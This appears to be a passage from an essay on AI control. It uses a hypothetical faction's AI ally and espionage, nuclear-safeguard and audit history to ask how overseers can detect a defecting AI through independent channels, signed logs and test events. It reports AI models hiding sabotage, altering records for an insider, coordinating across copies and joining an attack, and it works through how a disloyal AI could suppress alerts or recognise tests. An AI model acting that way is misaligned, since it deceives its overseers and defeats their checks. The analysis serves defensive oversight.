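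In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the share of variance does not show how large the errors are. A model whose errors were tiny but mostly random would count as very incoherent, yet could still pursue a goal competently. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion. In replies to RobertM, members of the team admitted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some of the implications. One reply still defended the main idea, arguing that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues will probably differ between copies and change over time.

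An average over many tasks could also miss the kind of disloyalty that matters to the League. Suppose its AI always buried alerts about the disconnection plan and made only random mistakes with everything else. Those few consistent errors would hardly affect the average, so the League would have to test the AI's handling of these alerts separately. Even then, a consistent error would not prove that the AI had a hidden aim, because a badly worded instruction could have the same effect.

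### Whether copies of one model would act together

The League could be running a separate copy of the model for each of the four jobs. Human conspirators have to find and trust one another, and they can expose one another, as Burgess exposed Philby by fleeing. Copies of a model have had the same training, so if one would hide an alert, another in the same situation might too, without the two communicating.

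But copies do not always make the same choice. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs, disclosed it in 8 and did not interfere in one. If each of four copies independently chose to hide something 55% of the time, all four would do so about 9% of the time. That figure could be much higher if the copies could read one another's messages, because their choices would no longer be independent. In July, more than half of the OpenAI agents on the shared message board, but far from all of them, joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also lists an April 2026 study in which teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

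The League could use another company's model for one of the jobs, which would probably make it harder for the two models to coordinate. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models make increasingly similar errors as they improve, so both could miss the same alert without coordinating.

### If the AI has no plan

Even if the AI has no aims of its own, the League's backer may have some. The backer could have trained a secret loyalty into the AI, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with some of their models. The espionage comparison would then fit well, because the AI would be a controlled source and the backer would supply the patience and lasting purpose.

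Someone inside the League could also use the AI to hide something. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who was closing down his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to remove a spreadsheet line that recorded a $35,000 transfer to himself. The model removed it, but later refused to rewrite the board's minutes for him. In another run, it warned the investors about him. If a League official asked the AI to alter the access log, it might comply, or it might tell the chair.

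If nobody has a plan and the AI is just careless, the conditions about feedback, a consistent story and patience don't matter. A careless AI does not change its behaviour when an officer becomes suspicious, and asking it again will often recover what it left out. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from the same model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same.

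The AI's place on the channels and the chair's readiness to believe a calm summary still matter just as much. If the AI accidentally drops one alert in ten, the chair has a 10% chance of never hearing about the 02:40 log-in, whether the person using the clerk's account was an enemy agent, a thief or the clerk himself.

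## Channels outside the ally's control, and the cost of suspicion

A faction takes an AI ally to do work that nobody else has time for, so it cannot keep the AI away from everything. But it can keep a few simple channels out of the AI's reach. On the morning after the 02:40 log-in, the League's head of security could telephone the supply clerk and ask whether he had opened the file. If the clerk had spent the night at his sister's wedding, the League would know, without asking the AI, that someone or something else had used his account. The call is an independent channel as long as the AI doesn't run the telephone exchange.

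### What makes a channel independent

To check whether a channel is independent, the League has to ask who owns the instrument that registers an event, who holds the record, who interprets it and who delivers the result. If the answer to any of these questions is the ally, the channel is not independent.

Another party can control a channel by supplying the equipment or by keeping the records. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, gave its members pagers because it believed Israel was tracking their phones. Israeli intelligence had secretly supplied the pagers with explosives inside, and set them off in September 2024. In Iran, nuclear inspectors' cameras continued filming at several sites from February 2021, but the inspectors could not see the footage from their own cameras because Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over only if it got relief from sanctions.

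Interpretation and delivery are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary office work. Suppose the League's power office reads the electricity meter on the server building, while its treasurer keeps a ledger of payments to outside computing firms. The meter would show extra electricity use if the AI did unauthorised work at night, and the ledger would show payments if it rented computers elsewhere. The two officials have never met and share no records. But both send their figures to the chair's office, where the AI turns them into two lines of the morning summary. If it leaves those lines out, both channels fail at once, even though the meter and the ledger are accurate.

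Suppose, as before, that each channel would raise an alarm in a given month with probability 0.4 if the AI were defecting and 0.02 if it were loyal. If the two reports reach the chair separately, a month with no alarms lowers the probability of defection from 10% to 4%. If a defecting AI would suppress both alarms, the correct probability is 10.4%, but a chair who doesn't realise that the AI summarises both reports will still believe it is 4%.

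This could happen even if the AI were loyal. If it overlooked one alarm in ten at random, it would miss both only about once in a hundred times. But if it overlooked them because it treats all weekly figures as routine, it would usually miss both. Either official could easily guard against this by taking a paper copy to the chair.

### Nuclear seals, cameras and shared instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it works in buildings those states own. About 275 inspectors regularly visit sites, and they have more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. On most days nobody from the agency is at most of them, so the inspectors leave seals and cameras behind.

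The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes metal seals that each have unique markings inside. The agency records these markings before an inspector attaches the seal to a door or a piece of equipment. Tampering changes the markings, so agency staff examine the seal after an inspector sends it back, and they never reuse it. Anyone with cutters can still open the door, but it is hard to do so secretly. Newer cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, and their long-lasting batteries keep them running if a state cuts off the electricity.

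At highly automated plants, separate instruments for the inspectors can be too expensive, so their agency shares equipment with the plant's operator. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the precautions. It assumes an opponent with a state's resources who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and who can make exact copies of its casings. The sensors and cables therefore go inside enclosures that show tampering. The equipment must also add a cryptographic check to each reading before the operator has any chance to alter it. The check shows which sensor produced the reading, when, and whether anyone has changed it since.

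The inspectors also hold back their readings until the operator has declared how much material he has. Every measurement contains some error. If an operator knew that the inspectors' scale had read two kilograms low, he could remove two kilograms and declare the lower figure. Holding back the reading denies him the kind of feedback that MI5 got from German radio traffic.

Operators often find these protections insulting and ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that trusting operators in the way they want would allow them to alter the data. They add that without the protections, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has tampered with the agency's equipment.

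If the League followed this example, its file server would number and sign each log entry before the AI received it, using a key the AI could not read. A changed entry would then fail the signature check, and a missing one would leave a gap in the numbers. But neither precaution would help with a file that the audit settings did not cover.

Inspectors have the same weakness on a much larger scale. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. An operator can also change what an instrument measures without touching the instrument, for example by putting shielding around the material.

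The agency also needs the state's consent. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), from a European association for safeguards research, describes an agreement that lets the IAEA install its own cameras and apply its own seals only "if so agreed". In Disarmament Diplomacy, critics object that the agency took some of its seals, almost unchanged, from devices the United States had developed for domestic use. American laboratory staff replied that they had modified the seals first, but the critics examined them and found the changes very minor. An inspector's seal may have to resist tampering by a government with its own workshops, while a domestic seal mainly has to defeat a thief or a dishonest employee.

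### Why auditors may not check their own work

A company's auditor faces a milder version of the same difficulty, because the company pays the auditor and supplies most of the records. To keep auditors from checking their own work, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed company from also keeping that company's books, designing its financial information systems or running its internal audit.

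Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing it in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. The money was one worry, but even an honest accountant who reviews accounts he prepared himself is likely to repeat his original assumptions and miss the same mistake. An AI that checks its own summary could do this too, so asking it whether it has left anything out is a weak test.

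The rules do not protect an auditor from a forged document. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in 2003, claimed to have almost €4 billion in an account at Bank of America. The auditors rightly wrote to the bank, an independent source, to confirm it. By most accounts, however, they let Parmalat post the letter, which gave the company control of the delivery, and the reply was a forgery.

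### Questions with known answers

You can also test a channel by putting something into it and seeing what comes out. In May 1942 American codebreakers believed that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. They had the base send a false, unencrypted radio report that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The order to send the false report had gone to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept.

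Counter-intelligence officers similarly ask an agent questions they can already answer, or give him an item and watch where it turns up. At the League, the head of security could open the disconnection plan at night from a borrowed account and see whether the chair hears of it. He would have to arrange this in person, since an AI that had read his plans would also know the right answer.

Passing such a test is good evidence only if the AI can't tell the test from a real event. Suppose a disloyal AI suppresses every alert about the plan that it believes is real, but recognises four tests out of five and reports those. It would pass ten tests in a row about 11% of the time. If it recognised 99 tests out of 100, it would pass all ten about 90% of the time, and the chair would learn almost nothing from the result. Ames made this problem worse for the CIA by telling the Soviets how the agency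 checked its agents.

A failed test is also ambiguous. A loyal but careless AI that loses one alert in ten would fail at least one of the ten tests about 65% of the time. The League would learn that the channel is unreliable, which it needed to know, but not why. The method also cannot reveal changes to a kind of report that nobody thought to test.

### Reforms after Ames and Hanssen

In October 1995 Deutch responded to the CIA's unlabelled reports by announcing an outside check on sensitive reports from human sources. The National Intelligence Council, which produced assessments for the whole government, would manage the check instead of the directorate that ran the agents. He also wanted analysts and counter-intelligence officers to help judge each source from the start, so that the officer who had recruited an agent would no longer be the main person vouching for him.

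This directly addresses the missing labels, but it is much weaker against a controlled source whom nobody suspects, because the reviewers have no label to ask for. The reviewers also depend on what the directorate tells them about its agents, and Deutch promised to avoid "excessive intrusion into operations."

After the Hanssen case, the Justice Department's inspector general made 21 recommendations to the FBI, then assessed its progress on them in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2007). One was to create a permanent unit solely to look for spies inside the FBI, which would study lost operations for patterns even without an allegation. The FBI created a unit in 2002 but gave it two other programmes, and disagreed that it should work only on penetrations. The inspector general also wanted someone from the CIA in the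 section that investigated such cases, to help keep its judgements impartial. By 2007 the FBI had asked the CIA for someone, and the CIA had agreed verbally.

Other recommendations concerned money and access. Hanssen told investigators that a proper financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most, but an AI acting for itself has no bank account to examine. The principle that people with unusually broad access should face closer scrutiny applies much better to AI. The League's AI can see more than any official can, and the League probably checks it less than it checks a new clerk.

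The case of Leandro Aragoncillo tested the FBI's reforms. Aragoncillo, an analyst the FBI hired in 2004, passed a polygraph and then searched its files for material on the Philippines, where he was born. He printed or downloaded 101 sensitive documents and gave them to current and former Philippine officials. In November 2004 a colleague walked past his desk and saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, so she reported it the same day, mentioning that people had become more careful since Hanssen.

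The security officer doubted that anyone would misuse the files on a screen facing the room. The system had an audit log, but nobody checked Aragoncillo's use of the system until the following July. The response was then fast, and the unit responsible for penetrations heard about it that day. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General took this as mixed evidence about the reforms. The polygraph had not detected him, and the log had recorded his activity for eight months before anyone checked it, while a colleague with no special equipment noticed him at once. Her warning then failed because no rule required anyone to act on it.

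### The channels the League has left

People who notice things are probably the League's best remaining channel. Unlike a log, a person can recognise that something is odd without having decided beforehand what to look for. But a guard or a clerk sees little of what happens inside a computer, and may stay quiet if the last person who complained got into trouble.

Electricity bills, fuel gauges and a telephone company's records of long calls can reveal some of what people miss, because they record the use of things an AI might need in order to act. If a meter sends its readings over the League's network, though, the AI may be able to change them, so someone has to walk over and read the dial. Even an accurate meter shows only that the servers used more power on Tuesday, which could be because of the AI or a broken cooling fan.

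Outside institutions keep records for their own reasons. A bank's record of the payments it made for the League doesn't depend on what the AI has written in the League's accounts. Other partners are less neutral. The foreign backer, for example, knows more about the AI than anyone in the League, but it supplied the system and may want the League to keep using it.

Victims often find out early because they are the ones harmed. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If the League's AI were stealing from a fishing co-operative, the co-operative might notice before the chair did. But it would need to know whom to tell, and the AI would sort any complaint sent to the League's general address. The AI would also have done some of the damage by then, and victims can't report preparations that haven't yet affected anyone.

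### A warning from the rival

The central government, which is fighting the League, might learn of a defection before the League did, either because the AI had approached it or because its spies had seen messages the League never saw. But the government also has a motive to frighten its enemy into switching off the AI, the League's best source of analysis. If the government would send a warning whether or not the AI was loyal, the warning is almost worthless as evidence. Stalin thought this of Churchill's warnings about a German invasion.

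Suppose the government would warn the League 60% of the time if the AI were defecting and 50% of the time if it were loyal. A warning alone should then raise the chair's estimate from 10% to only about 12%. The government's silence would be nearly as uninformative, and if the AI were defecting to the government, the chair should expect silence.

The warning is more useful if it includes a claim the League can check without the AI. Suppose the government claims that the AI sent it the disconnection plan over a particular line at 03:10 on 14 March. The League gets the telephone company's paper records, which show a long transmission at that minute. If the chair would expect such a match 70% of the time when the AI is defecting and 5% of the time when it is loyal, the estimated probability of defection rises to about 65%. But the records would confirm the leak without identifying who was responsible,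 and a human spy with access to the line could have sent the plan instead. If the chair thinks this possibility raises the chance of a match with a loyal AI to 30%, the estimate reaches only about 24%.

A shared danger also makes a rival's warning more believable. On 7 March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow warned its citizens that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts. American officials also passed information to Russia privately, but on 19 March Vladimir Putin publicly called such warnings blackmail. Three days later, gunmen attacked a concert hall outside Moscow and killed more than 140 people.

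Russia had reasons to doubt the warning. The two governments were bitter opponents over Ukraine, and the embassy had told people to avoid crowds for 48 hours, but no attack came in that time. Still, the United States and Russia had a common enemy in Islamic State, which claimed the later attack. The Americans had also given the same warning to their own citizens, and had little to gain from frightening them for nothing. The League could similarly ask whether an AI that had turned on it would endanger its rival, the central government, too. It should also ask whether the government's own AI wrote the warning.

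### Angleton's search for moles

A faction that takes these dangers seriously can still ruin itself by suspecting everyone. James Angleton, who ran counter-intelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, is the usual example. He learned about the Double Cross System as a young officer in wartime London, and later became friendly with Philby. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) counts 22 recorded meetings between them at the CIA. Angleton therefore knew how completely one service could fool another, and that a charming colleague could be a Soviet agent.

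In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Helsinki. At first he knew of only one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha. By October 1964 he was naming five suspects and thought there might be thirty. Apart from Sasha, he had inferred the others from CIA files, which Angleton had helped him see, and from his general ideas about how the KGB operated. The FBI joined the search that November and left after about three months, having concluded that his claims had no basis.

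Sasha was real and was identified as Igor Orlov, who by then no longer worked for the agency. Before that, investigators had suspected Peter Karlow, partly because his original surname began with the right letter. The FBI decided that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. The career of another officer, Richard Kovich, came to a halt. Congress eventually passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. David Murphy, who headed the CIA's Soviet division and had come to share many of Angleton's suspicions, became a suspect as well.

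Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, suffered much more. He contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962, gave it a lead to a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and defected in early 1964. He said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. The claim mattered a great deal if true, and Angleton and Golitsyn were already convinced that Moscow had sent Nosenko. The CIA kept him in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years.

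The agency's tests of Nosenko were unlikely to clear him. According to Royden, the man who gave him his first polygraph test had heard beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the aim was to break his story. Officers also doubted him because his information on Soviet policy and forces was "practically nil". According to a CIA memorandum, the agency's clandestine service had three people qualified to judge that information, but nobody had asked them. In 1968 the agency's security office concluded that he was genuine.

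In 1976 a former senior officer, John Hart, led a study of the affair for the CIA. He found that the theory of a vast Soviet deception had made it impossible to check reports in the ordinary way, by comparing them with reports from other sources. If Moscow might be directing every source, there were no "valid independent sources" left. Nosenko had suggested two Soviet diplomats, both old friends of his, as possible recruits. The CIA had separate evidence that each might be open to an approach, but Murphy's division treated this confirmation as a sign that the KGB was offering them.

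Angleton applied the same reasoning to people who had already proved their worth. He never accepted Michał Goleniewski, the Polish officer whose information had exposed Felfe, as a genuine defector. A League chair who thought like this would decide that the AI had bribed the guard, and that the telephone company's records agreed with the guard because the AI had tampered with them.

The CIA's losses from this suspicion are hard to establish. Veterans told Royden that it had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Hart's team thought it had set them back by years. But the team lacked the time to review the files on potential recruits, and admitted that "nobody knows" how many agents the agency had missed. Most of the CIA's best Soviet sources had volunteered, so treating volunteers as plants was a damaging mistake. Yet the agency kept running some of the men Angleton distrusted. Dmitri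 Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom Angleton considered a plant, remained a highly productive source well into the 1970s, so "paralysed" is probably too strong for the whole period.

Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, treats Angleton more fairly than most accounts do. Western services lost agents and discovered spies in their ranks between 1959 and 1963, and Robarge, a CIA historian, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the CIA had been penetrated too. Nobody has identified a Soviet penetration of the agency during Angleton's time except Sasha, though it is debatable how much credit Angleton deserves for that record. His staff also helped to uncover Soviet spies in other Western countries. Robarge still concludes that Angleton did more harm than good.

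Tennent Bagley, who handled Nosenko's case, never accepted the official verdict. He argued that Nosenko first approached the CIA to hide Soviet agents who had been in American intelligence since at least the late 1950s. Robarge notes that critics object to Bagley's reliance on unnamed former KGB officers. I agree with Bagley's general point that a genuine lead doesn't prove a source is honest, since Felfe's successes included many genuine leads. But by 1976 five specialists had spent about six months on the case without finding substantial support for the doubts about Nosenko.

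Angleton also controlled much of what his superiors knew about the search. He preferred talking to writing, and his staff never produced a complete written account of the threat it believed in. Hart's study for the CIA largely excused the agency's directors because the reports they received had been inaccurate. That is rather generous, since Richard Helms, then head of operations and later director, had approved Nosenko's isolation. Royden concludes that no counter-intelligence officer should have unchecked authority. For the League, this means the official who suspects the AI should not be the chair's only source on whether the suspicion is true.

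### Working without the AI in wartime

Keeping work away from the AI takes extra time even when nobody is paranoid. Reading all three hundred of a day's alerts at three minutes each would take fifteen hours, nearly the whole working day of both security officers. They could instead read thirty at random from the 260 that the AI ranks lowest, which would take an hour and a half. If the AI buried one important alert every day, they would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one within twenty days. But they would have an 88% chance of missing a single buried alert, like Tuesday's.

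In a conflict, the delay may matter more than the hours of work. Suppose the AI can turn forty field reports into a map of the front in ten minutes, and the League's staff need four hours. The wait wouldn't matter for next month's fuel order, but it could be fatal for a battalion in the path of an attack, especially if the enemy's AI also takes ten minutes. Avoiding an unsafe channel has caused delays before, as when Volkov's offer went to London by diplomatic bag.

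The League can reduce the burden by choosing which work to keep from the AI. The disconnection plan, the head of security's inquiries and the chair's dealings with the bank are small and seldom urgent, so people can handle them on paper. The map of the front is urgent and nobody can make it fast enough by hand, so the League will probably leave it to the AI and send a scout to check a few positions.

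The war also changes how likely a defection must be before the chair should disconnect the AI. If an undetected defection would harm the League four times as much as giving up a loyal AI, the chair should disconnect the AI once the chance of defection passes 20%. During an enemy offensive, the AI's help might be worth twice as much. If the harm from a defection stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 33%, and a chair who estimated the chance at 25% would have to keep the AI connected. In practice, a defection during an offensive would probably do more harm too, which would lower the threshold again. The chair would have to estimate both the harm from a defection and the value of the AI's help with very little time to check anything.
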